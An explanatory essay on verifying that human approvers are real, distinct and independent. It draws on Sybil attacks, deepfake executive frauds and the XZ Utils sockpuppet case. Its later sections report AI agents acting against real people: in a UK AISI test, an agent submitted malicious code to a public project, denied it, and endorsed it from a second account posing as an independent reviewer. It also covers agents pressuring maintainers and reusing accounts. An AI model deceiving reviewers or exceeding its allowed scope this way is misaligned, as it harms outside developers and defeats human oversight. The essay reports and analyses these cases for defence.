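# Verifying That Human Approvers Are Real, Distinct and Independent People

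## What a rule of several approvers assumes

Multi-party approval is a rule that an action goes ahead only if at least k people out of a pool of n approve it. Companies apply it to large payments, software projects to changes in their code, and some AI developers to the release of a protected model. The rule is meant to prevent one mistaken, deceived or dishonest person from doing damage alone.

A company is about to pay $2 million to a new supplier. The treasurer signs the payment, and the bank's software holds it until the finance director also signs. Her signature makes theft harder only if a person, not a script, used her account, and that person was the finance director, not somebody holding her phone. She and the treasurer must also be two people, which in effect stops being true if she leaves him her password when she goes on holiday. She must have looked at the invoice and been willing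 to refuse a bad one, rather than signing because the treasurer already had. The two must also not have agreed to steal the money together.

The bank's software can confirm almost none of this. It registers two approvals from two accounts. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so the unit of accountability. The software counts principals, which may be accounts or keys, although whoever writes a two-approver rule has people in mind.

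### Four questions

The conditions in the payment example sort into four questions:

1. Is there a living human behind the approval?
2. Is that human the named person?
3. Are the approvers different people?
4. Do they decide independently?

A yes to one of these four questions is very weak evidence of a yes to the others. A thief with the finance director's phone is a living human, but not the finance director. A treasurer who controls a second account under his own name is alive and correctly identified, but he is counted twice. Two officers can be real, correctly identified and separate people, but they are not independent if both trust the same email forged in the chief executive's name. Remedies are limited in the same way, so it matters which of the four questions each one addresses.

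### Proofing, authentication and liveness

Two easily confused checks help establish whether the approver is the named person. Identity proofing, usually done once at enrolment, establishes which real person an account belongs to. In the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an applicant gives evidence of identity to the organisation that will issue the account. Authentication happens later, each time the account is used, and checks that the user is the person to whom the organisation issued it.

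The company checked the finance director's passport when she joined, which is called proofing. She logs in each morning with a security key, which is called authentication. If the passport check was careless, each later login confirms only that the same person has returned, and that person may be an impostor.

Authentication also doesn't prove that the person using an account is its rightful owner. NIST's *Glossary* defines it as a process in which a claimant proves possession and control of an authenticator bound to the account, such as a password or a cryptographic device. The inference that the claimant is the owner is good when the device is hard to copy and the owner keeps it on her, and poor when she lends it out.

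A liveness check tests whether a face, voice or fingerprint comes from a person present now rather than from a copy. NIST places it among the defences against presentation attacks, such as holding a photograph up to the camera. A test designed to catch a mask in front of a lens may miss an injection attack, in which the attacker feeds forged images or video directly into the program. Even a perfect liveness check doesn't establish who is present, whether she has a second account, or what she knows about the payment.

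### One person with several accounts

The standard treatment of whether approvers are different people comes from work on computer networks. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examined peer-to-peer systems, which keep copies of data on several strangers' machines so that no single bad machine can destroy it. This protection fails if those machines are really one machine under several names. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack, and the term is still used. In an approval system, it means that one party gains influence by controlling many accounts that appear to belong to different people.

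Douceur distinguishes entities, the actual participants, from identities, the names under which they appear. To tell whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different entities, a participant can ask a trusted agency, run its own tests, or take the word of others.

A system that tests identities itself must demand something that a single entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as ten participants. If the tests do not all run at once, the attacker can reuse the same machine for an unlimited number of false identities, one after another. Relying on existing members to vouch for new ones has a similar weakness. If the system admits anyone vouched for by q accepted identities, an attacker who has got q false identities accepted can use them to vouch for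 as many more as he likes.

If a system can tolerate a share φ of hostile identities, and each hostile participant can present g identities, the system can tolerate only a share φ/g of hostile participants. For example, a network that can tolerate up to a third of its identities being hostile can tolerate only one hostile participant in fifteen if each hostile participant can present five identities.

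Douceur concludes that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large system could meet. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he gives no method for ensuring that each entity gets exactly one identity, and that in practice somebody has to do this by hand or in person. The authority must also find and cancel lost and stolen identities.

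His theorems are about machines, and people do not differ in resources in quite the same way, but his conclusion roughly applies to them too. A company's personnel department acts as a kind of central authority, so a treasurer cannot easily pose as three officers. Members of an open-source software project may know its reviewers only by name and email address, in which case inventing a reviewer takes little more than the time to write his messages. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real human who holds no other account in the same system. It is an attempt to supply the missing authority without necessarily revealing names.

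Even a careful authority can detect duplicates only within its own records. NIST uses the term identity resolution for singling out one individual within the population an issuer serves. If two companies must approve a transaction and each keeps its own list of staff, a person who works for both under a different name at each could sign twice unless somebody compares the lists.

### Separation of duties

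Independence between approvers is the oldest of these concerns. Long before computers, bookkeepers practised separation of duties, which means splitting a task so that no single person can both start and complete it.

The rule of several approvers entered computer security by two routes. The first was separation of privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protection mechanisms, which says that, where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is better than a lock that needs one. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the idea applied to computers, and their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the two people who must both give the command before a nuclear weapon fires. Once different parties hold the keys, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information. For deception, that holds only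 if the same deception, such as a forged email sent to both key-holders, cannot reach them both.

The other route came from accounting. In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney compared military with commercial security. Military systems had concentrated on keeping secrets, while businesses worried more about fraud and error, for which the important control was to divide the work. In their example of a purchase, different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment. That October, the field's professional bodies and two government centres sponsored a three-day meeting in response to the paper, which is covered in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

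In the purchase example, the clerk who records the goods has seen whether they arrived at the warehouse, so he has evidence that did not come from the person who placed the order. In the case of the $2 million payment, the finance director who adds a second signature to the treasurer's form may have only the form to go on. A second approval based on the same document is a much weaker check than one based on separate evidence.

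Neither arrangement stops collusion, a secret agreement between people whose job includes checking each other. Colluding approvers pass every identity check without faking anything, because they are two real people using their own identities. Separation of duties still makes fraud harder by forcing a fraudster to find a partner, which takes effort and carries some risk of exposure.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

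Suppose each approver has a 0.1 probability of approving a fraudulent request. If the approvers are independent, the probabilities multiply. Two approvers will both approve it with probability 0.01, and three with probability 0.001, so each extra signature cuts the risk by a factor of ten. This calculation is most of the appeal of requiring more signatures.

Safety engineers learned to distrust the assumption that failures are independent. They use redundant parts for the same reason that companies use redundant approvers, but one event, such as a flood or a faulty batch, can disable all the parts together, which is called a common-cause failure. A simple way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of failures have a common cause. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe it as the de facto model, because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers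 it.

To apply the model to approvers, let b be the share of an approver's failures that come from a cause common to all of them, such as the same forged email or the same compromised screen. With probability bp the common cause occurs and everyone fails together. The remaining failures, with probability (1 − b)p for each approver, are independent and multiply as before. The probability that all k approvers fail is then

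bp + ((1 − b)p)^k

With p = 0.1 and b = 0.2, two approvers fail together with probability 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, and three with probability 0.02 + 0.08³ = 0.0205. (The sum slightly overcounts cases in which both kinds of failure happen at once, but at these values the difference appears only in the fourth decimal place.)

| Approvers required | Independent (b = 0) | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
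| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 | 0.0264 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 0.0205 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0200 |

When b is 0.2, the third approver cuts the risk by less than a quarter, rather than by the expected factor of ten. The fourth barely reduces it, and no number of approvers can bring it below bp, which is 0.02. Halving b helps more than adding the third approver, since two approvers with b = 0.1 are safer than three with b = 0.2. So a company with money for one improvement might do better to give its second approver a separate source of information than to appoint a third. A related principle from Saltzer and Schroeder is to minimise the machinery that users have in common.

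All these numbers are illustrative, and neither 0.1 nor 0.2 is an estimate for a real finance department. The model is also crude, because its common cause affects either everyone or no one, while people influence each other by degrees. Analysts of nuclear plant safety treat human errors as dependent because one person's failure can make the next more likely. If the treasurer and the finance director would each approve a bad payment one time in ten when judging it alone, but the director would approve it one time in two after seeing the treasurer's signature, the pair fails with probability 0.05, even if no outside event affects them both.

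The extreme case is a Sybil attack, in which one person holds all the accounts. Then b is 1, and the formula gives p no matter how many accounts sign. If that person is also the thief, p is 1 too.

A larger pool of approvers also weakens the rule. "Any two out of five" is convenient when people travel, but it lets an attacker try all five. With p = 0.1 and full independence, the chance that at least two of the five give way is about 0.08, eight times the figure for two fixed approvers. This assumes that nobody who refuses warns the others, so a habit of reporting odd requests would help quite a lot.

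### What AI has made cheaper

AI has made it easier to fake faces, voices and written personas, and to keep up the correspondence that makes a persona believable. Criminals use it to generate fake profiles, cloned voices, identity documents and videos, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Deepfaked executives on video calls are another example. Chat software can write emails in the tone and vocabulary of a particular company's leadership, according to SecureWorld's *FBI*. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) gives a second-hand account of a tool that Eric Huber of TD Bank demonstrated in August 2026. The tool drafts replies on behalf of an invented persona and has voice cloning built in. Huber stressed that a person still runs the scam.

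It is harder to say how much of this has reached company approvals. For 2025 the FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses across all kinds of fraud. Business email compromise includes posing as an executive to get a payment made. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts AI-related losses in that category at just over $30 million, about one per cent of the $3.05 billion total that SecureWorld gives. The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, and victims who didn't notice that a voice was cloned could not have reported it.

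Experiments on voices also show that listeners are often fooled, though the results differ on how often. Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment with clones of more than 200 speakers, in which listeners took clone and original for the same person in about 80% of trials. Clones were less convincing in *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), where listeners who compared a clone with a genuine recording of the public figure it imitated heard two different people 41% of the time. The clone still passed in 59% of comparisons, far above the 0.1 in the worked example, though a listener in an experiment has no money at stake and no invoice to check.

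Easier impersonation raises p for any approver who relies on a familiar voice or a plausible email. It probably raises b too, because one operator can now write to the treasurer as the supplier and to the finance director as the chief executive, keep both conversations going for weeks, and use each story to back up the other.

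## Impersonated executives and lawyers: the Arup call and the New York indictment

In January 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong joined a video call with several people who looked and sounded like his colleagues. He then sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to fraudsters. Police did not name his employer, but Fortune (2024) identified it that May as Arup, a British engineering firm.

### The Arup call

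Most of the public detail comes from Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent in the Hong Kong police. The fraud began with a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The worker suspected a phishing email. ABC17 News' *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call* reports that he dropped his doubts after the call because he recognised the other people on it. Chan told the broadcaster RTHK (2024) that the worker was the only real person there. The worker made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud only when he spoke to head office, and police received a report on 29 January.

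The worker did suspect the message, and he used the call to check it, but whoever sent the message had also arranged the call.

The fakes may have been quite simple. Chan believed that the fraudster had downloaded videos of real meetings in advance and used AI to add false voices. The "chief financial officer" spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. If Chan was right, the worker was watching something closer to a recording than a conversation, and an unexpected question might have exposed it. But he was speaking within days of the report, and this was not a forensic finding.

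Much less is public about how the transfers were approved. They averaged about US$1.7 million each, close to the size of the payment to the new supplier in the earlier example. In their statements, the police describe one worker making the transfers and mention no second approver. Kong, in *‘Everyone looked real’*, writes of deceived "employees" in the plural, so somebody else may have been involved. Arup's rules may have let one person send such sums, which would mean there was no multi-party approval to defeat. It is also possible that a colleague released the payments on the worker's word, so that deceiving the worker was enough to get both approvals.

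Either way, the fraudsters did not need to break into an approver's account. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, has stressed that nobody compromised the company's systems, and he prefers the term "technology-enhanced social engineering", according to the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*. A perfect login system would have correctly confirmed that the worker was making the transfers. The bank never asked for approval from the people impersonated on the call. The fraudsters used their faces to influence the worker, whose approval it did rely on.

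### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, over an alleged series of similar frauds. The announcement, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (US Department of Justice, 2026), uses "super intelligence" for what news reports call AI. Police had arrested two of the men in Spain and one in Britain between June and September, and the US extradition requests were still pending. No court has yet tested the charges.

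Prosecutors allege that the group took more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. The group often targeted accounting departments, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story. An employee would get an email in the chief executive's name asking for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call that followed, a member of the group used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The caller then told the employee to contact a lawyer at a large law firm who was supposedly working on the same deal. That lawyer, also an impostor, told the employee where to wire the money.

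Soall allegedly played most of the lawyers. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that he had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", meant partly to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues. If the charges are true, the script suggests that the conspirators saw such conversations as a serious threat to the scheme.

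Prosecutors itemised six losses, which ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists:

| Company | Alleged loss |
| --- | --- |
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

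These add up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. If the other losses were of similar size, about two dozen companies paid. The Associated Press also reports that the group targeted thousands of companies, so the great majority of attempts must have failed. Many of them may have got no further than an unanswered email, so the overall failure rate gives almost no information about how often an employee who reached the supposed lawyer went on to pay.

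*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes one attempt that failed. In October 2024 an employee at a New York investment firm received a message that appeared to come from the chief executive, asking for a nondisclosure agreement and sending the employee to a lawyer. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment. Edelson does not explain what made the department suspicious. The department's decision was a second check by people outside the conversation with the impostors, and it worked even though the first approver was completely deceived.

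### Why the lawyer was no second check

The alleged scheme looks a lot like what many people would call checking. The employee hears from the chief executive, then speaks to a different person, at a different organisation, on a different number, and the two accounts agree.

The trouble is that the confirmation would have come whether or not the deal was real. Suppose that after the chief executive's call the employee thinks there is a 20% chance of fraud, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 4. What the lawyer's confirmation should do to those odds depends on this ratio:

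(probability of confirmation if the request is a fraud) / (probability of confirmation if it is genuine)

A real lawyer working on a real deal would almost certainly confirm it. An accomplice would too, because his role is to support the fraud. The ratio is therefore about 1, and the chance of fraud remains 20%. If anything, the ratio is slightly above 1, because real lawyers are sometimes in court or unwilling to discuss a client with a stranger, while an accomplice is always available and willing to confirm.

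Now suppose the employee ignores the number he was given, finds the law firm's switchboard for himself and asks for the lawyer by name. A fraud would survive this only if the attackers had also got inside the law firm or its telephone system. Put that at 2%. The odds of fraud fall from 0.25 to 0.005, or about half of one per cent. (The 20% and the 2% are both made up, but the conclusion holds for any numbers of roughly this kind.)

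The second conversation counts as an out-of-band check, which confirms a request through a channel that the requester did not choose and does not control. The first conversation also used a separate channel, but the requester had chosen it, as in the Arup call. The four or five familiar colleagues on that call all arrived through one invitation, so together they were only about as strong evidence as the invitation itself (b = 1 in the beta-factor model). They would have been much stronger evidence than a single colleague if the worker had rung each of them.

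### Can people recognise a fake?

None of this would be necessary if employees could hear or see that the chief executive was fake. The evidence that they can was weak before the current generation of tools, and it has not improved.

*Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (2024), a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, pooled 56 older papers with 86,155 participants. Across all types of material, people classified 55.5% of items correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% confidence interval was 48.9% to 62.1%, so people may have done no better than chance. Accuracy was about 57% for video and 62% for audio, though the audio figure rested on only eight results. Training with feedback, software assistance and similar measures raised accuracy to about 65%. The studies all date from 2024 or earlier and are best treated as historical evidence, but the forgers of the Arup call used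 tools from the same period.

*People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) is the source of the 80% figure given earlier, which came from listeners comparing a clone with the original speaker. The study also tested detection more directly by playing people single recordings and asking whether each voice was real or AI-generated. Listeners correctly identified the AI voices only about 60% of the time, a little better than guessing. The comparison task, in which the clones did very well, resembles an employee deciding whether a caller is his boss. The single-recording task is closer to the position of an employee who already suspects that the voice is fake.

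The 2026 tests described earlier do not change this conclusion much. However, nearly all of this research uses recordings, and a person on a live call can challenge the caller, which a listener in an experiment can't do. After the Arup case, a Hong Kong police inspector advised people to ask callers to move their heads or answer questions, according to The Decoder's *Multinational reportedly loses HKD 200 million to deepfake fraud*.

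Two studies tested systematic versions of that advice. Mittal, Hegde and Memon's *GOTCHA* (2024) set eight challenges for people on video, such as moving the head or covering part of the face, that tend to disrupt a real-time face swap. It measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine clip (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Human judges reached 0.886 and automated scoring reached 0.801. *PITCH* (2024), by Mittal and colleagues, tested 20 spoken challenges for voice calls, using recordings from 100 people and 1.6 million cloned samples. On a deliberately difficult subset, people alone were right 72.6% of the time and software alone 87.7%.

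That is a real improvement on passive listening. But a challenge works by exploiting something that current software does badly, and developers of face and voice software have good reason to fix it, so it seems unwise to rely on the 2024 list of challenges against the tools of late 2026. It is also awkward to ask one's chief executive to put a hand in front of her face.

### Detection software

Automated deepfake detectors have generally done well in the laboratory and much worse outside it. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020, more than 2,000 entrants trained detectors on videos of paid actors. The best detector on the public test set was right 82.56% of the time. On a hidden set that included clips from the internet, a different entrant's detector did best, at 65.18%.

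Audio detectors showed the same weakness. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022), Müller and colleagues took detectors developed on a standard benchmark and ran them on 37.9 hours of genuine and fake recordings of politicians and celebrities. Some did up to ten times worse than on the benchmark. The team suspected that the field had fitted its methods too closely to that benchmark.

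Chandra and colleagues made the broadest comparison of detectors in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025). They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that were circulating in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images on this material than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors and detectors that the researchers had retrained on part of the new material did better, but neither group matched human forensic analysts.

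A deepfake detector learns to recognize the traces left by the generators in its training data, so it may miss a fake made with a newer generator. The compression in an ordinary video call also removes some of the traces. A fraudster can test his fake on a commercial detector before he uses it, while the company gets only one attempt to catch it.

Suppose, generously, that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls. A large company has 10,000 calls with its executives in a year, and one is fake. The detector will probably catch it, but it will also flag about 500 genuine calls, and staff are likely to start assuming that every alarm is false. The detector is more useful if the company runs it only on calls that lead to a payment to a new account, which are fewer and more often fraudulent. Even then, a "genuine" result is a poor reason to skip other checks.

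Some companies now sell verification badges for video calls, which are meant to prove that a caller is real rather than detect signs of a fake.

### Checks that do not depend on recognising anyone

The usual advice is to ring the requester back on a number already on file. In the Arup case, doing this before the first transfer would very probably have saved HK$200 million, since the fraud ended when the worker spoke to head office. In the scheme described in the indictment, the employee would have had to ring the chief executive's office, or find the law firm's number independently and ring that. Either call would probably have been enough to stop the fraud.

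A call-back fails when the attacker controls the number. He may have persuaded a phone company to move it to his own device, or written earlier, posing as the executive, to have the contact list changed. An incoming call that displays the right number is no substitute, since callers can forge the display. A call-back also confirms only that the named person made the request. If a fake lawyer has deceived the real chief executive, she will sincerely confirm it.

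A shared question or code word can expose an impersonator, as it did in one well-known case at Ferrari. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that a Ferrari executive had taken a call that month from someone imitating the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller wanted help with a confidential acquisition, and earlier messages had mentioned a nondisclosure agreement. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days before, and the caller hung up.

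If Chan was right about the recorded videos, a question like this would have stopped the Arup fraud too. But the Ferrari executive knew Vigna personally. The conspirators in the New York case allegedly contacted lower-level employees (Greig, 2026, *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*). A clerk in an accounts department may never have spoken privately with the chief executive, and so would need a code word agreed in advance. The company then has to distribute the word safely, change it when people leave, and make sure staff ask for it rather than offer it. An attacker who has been reading the company's email may know both the code word and the answer to a personal question like the one about the book.

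A waiting period is the least certain of the three remedies, as a Singapore case from March 2025 shows. The victim joined a Zoom conference with a deepfaked chief executive, corresponded with a fake lawyer, and paid out more than US$499,000 the following day. He realised it was a scam one day later, when the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore and Hong Kong Police Force recover over $670,000 in a scam* (2025). The S$670,000 recovered is roughly the whole payment at the exchange rate in the police statement.

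A two-day hold might not have prevented this loss without help from the police. The victim became suspicious because of the second request, which the fraudsters might not have made until the first payment arrived, and they could have kept reassuring him during the hold. At Arup, the worker made his 15 transfers within a week, and nothing suggests that he had doubts in that time. A hold makes recovery easier and gives people time to check a request, but somebody still has to check it. It is most useful alongside a call-back by a person who was not on the original call.

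### Secrecy and hurry

Employees already know they should call back, and these frauds work by persuading them not to. A nondisclosure agreement makes consulting a colleague feel like misconduct, and a chief executive in a hurry makes calling back feel like insubordination, especially to junior staff. The Arup worker was rightly suspicious of the demand for secrecy, but a convincing call overcame that suspicion. Training people to be suspicious therefore has limited value if they also decide when their suspicion has been satisfied.

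Some requests for secrecy are legitimate, so telling staff that every one is a fraud does not help much. Companies negotiating a merger, for example, hire outside lawyers and restrict who may know about the deal.

The objection is strong when the check is optional but much weaker when it is mandatory. A company can set its payment system to hold any large transfer to a new account until a second person, who took no part in the discussion, calls the requester on a number from the company's own records. The size and destination of the payment then trigger the check, whether or not anyone finds the voice suspicious. All the payments in these cases presumably went to accounts that the victims had never paid before. The employee doesn't have to accuse his chief executive of being an impostor, because he can truthfully say that the system won't release the money. For confidential deals, the company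 can name a few people in the treasury or legal department whom staff may always consult, whatever confidentiality agreements they have signed.

The call-back delays honest payments, and the second person may come to treat it as a formality, or accept "I've just spoken to her" from the first employee instead of calling. Exceptions are probably the hardest part. Senior executives are used to waiving procedures, and a real emergency occasionally needs a payment within the hour. But if the chief executive can waive the call-back by telephone, so can anyone who can imitate her voice. An exception would need its own check, such as approval by two other officers whom the employee contacts himself.

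## Accounts that vouch for each other in open-source software

In code review, a change to a program goes in only after someone other than its author has read and approved it. On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, the author submits the change as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, decides whether to accept it.

The maintainer may never have met the author or anyone else who comments on the change. He sees account names and what each account has done before.

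### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools for Linux. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, use it. Yet one developer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it since 2009, and only about ten people were active in its chat channel. In October 2021, an account named "Jia Tan" began sending him small improvements.

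*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) uses the project's code history and mailing list to reconstruct what happened next. In May and June 2022, two accounts that were new to the list pressed Collin to do more and to bring in more maintainers. By then Tan was an obvious candidate. He gained the right to change the code that year. In December he published his first release and set up the project's home on GitHub, which made him its owner there. He did most of the maintenance in 2023, and in early 2024 he added a backdoor. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the backdoor let an attacker run commands on vulnerable servers without logging in.

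The backdoor went out in two releases, in February and March 2024. No reviewer found it. A Microsoft engineer who worked on a database uncovered it on 28 March while investigating why remote logins were using too much processor time. By then the bad versions had reached test editions of Linux but not the main ones. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

The accounts that complained in 2022 couldn't approve anything, but they created the impression that users were unhappy and that adding another maintainer was the solution. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) describes several anonymous or "sockpuppet" accounts that gradually pushed Collin into giving up control. In a project this small, a few accounts are enough. Two complaints are a lot when ten people are in the chat channel, though a company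 with thousands of customers could ignore them.

Tan, or whoever was behind him, very likely ran some of these accounts, but nobody has proved it. Przymus and Durieux counted eight new names on the mailing list in 2022, in addition to 29 earlier ones, and six of the eight were active only in that phase of the project. Some of them may have been ordinary users with an ordinary problem. The study found no direct link between the accounts, and it did not settle whether another account, which in June 2023 contributed a feature that the backdoor later needed, was part of the plot. Researchers with the whole public record and plenty of time could not establish which accounts belonged to one person, so Collin had little chance of doing it from the emails he received.

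### An agent that supplied its own witness

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, came across a much faster attempt in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of hacking ability in which an agent, an AI model that works alone over many steps, had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated company network. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35.

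In ten of the 122 runs, agents went outside the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), or roughly one in five Mythos 5 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to get into the simulated network, then submitted a harmful change to a public GitHub project that it had wrongly connected with the task. When a bystander warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then posted from a second account, claiming to have reviewed the code and seen no malware. Willison (2026) reproduces the exchange from AISI's technical report, along with a summary of the model's reasoning. The agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own denial, so that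 it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

The second account let one agent appear as two reviewers, but its endorsement was worth as little as the fake lawyer's in the New York indictment. The agent also emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names. In another part of the incident, one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so several agents could act through the same account.

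Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, so the one-in-five figure is not an estimate of how Mythos 5 behaves for ordinary customers, who don't get it in this configuration.

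People stopped the attack. The bystander who suspected the code had opened it in an isolated environment, and a maintainer refused to accept it. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the agent was still pressing for approval when it used up its token budget, the amount of text it could process. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and halted everything within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI says that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance rather than on any technical barrier. The same change could easily have gone to a tired maintainer working alone, with no bystander to examine it.

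### Did the agent think the maintainer was real?

The episode might be a misunderstanding rather than a deception if the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise. The early evidence was mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent judged GitHub to be "genuinely real" in one passage of its reasoning, but still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

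Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took such a summary from just before the agent submitted the harmful change and inserted up to 16 clarifications saying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four of them, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

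So a false belief about the maintainer can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest "motivated reasoning", in which the model tends towards whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. This is partly a guess about the model's training, which they could not inspect, but the errors were all in the same direction. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file. The agent had to answer the first of the four questions, whether a living human was behind an account, and it got the answer wrong by reading too much into the account's public traces.

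More than one model behaves this way. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in between 0% and 8%. Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but influenced a human reviewer in only 6%, perhaps because many of its runs ended early for technical reasons. Anthropic's newest models did much better, but they were also more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

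At least one autonomous agent has pressured a maintainer outside any test. According to Anthropic, a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs, rejected a change from the agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision, but it did not invent a supporter.

### The contributor at Fedora

On 27 May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote on Fedora's public mailing lists to a contributor whose account seemed to be running an AI agent. The account had assigned dozens of bug reports to itself, closed others for bugs that nobody had fixed, and posted confident explanations that were wrong. It had also proposed a faulty fix to Anaconda, Fedora's installer. When a maintainer objected, the agent replied with generated justifications that, in Williamson's words, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer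 into merging the fix".

The contributor replied the same day that somebody had compromised his credentials and that he was not behind the agent. The Anaconda team reverted the fix, but Fedora's developers then found that two of the agent's changes had already shipped in Anaconda 45.5.

Williamson was not sure whom he was talking to, because the GitHub account the contributor had named as his official one was an hour old and his emails did not read like his earlier ones. Williamson set out three possibilities. The contributor might be telling the truth, he might have been running the agent himself with no break-in, or an attacker might still control the email account and be writing the replies. Williamson said he did not know which was true, and nothing in the public discussion shows which was.

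The contributor also offered a code word to mark anything he had personally verified. But nobody had agreed on it in advance, and it came from the email account in doubt, so an attacker could have sent it. A company would phone the employee or walk over to his desk, but a volunteer project may not have a contributor's phone number or anyone who has met him.

Williamson found nothing outright malicious in what the account had done. It is unclear how much the contributor's reputation helped the agent. It probably helped in the bug tracker, since suspicious activity there began seven weeks before anyone raised concerns. But the Anaconda team thought they were dealing with "a new eager contributor", and Williamson traced related changes on GitHub to other accounts that he considered suspicious. In that project, the agent seems to have succeeded through persistence and plausible answers. A team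 member pointed out that the early stage of an attack like the one on XZ would look very similar.

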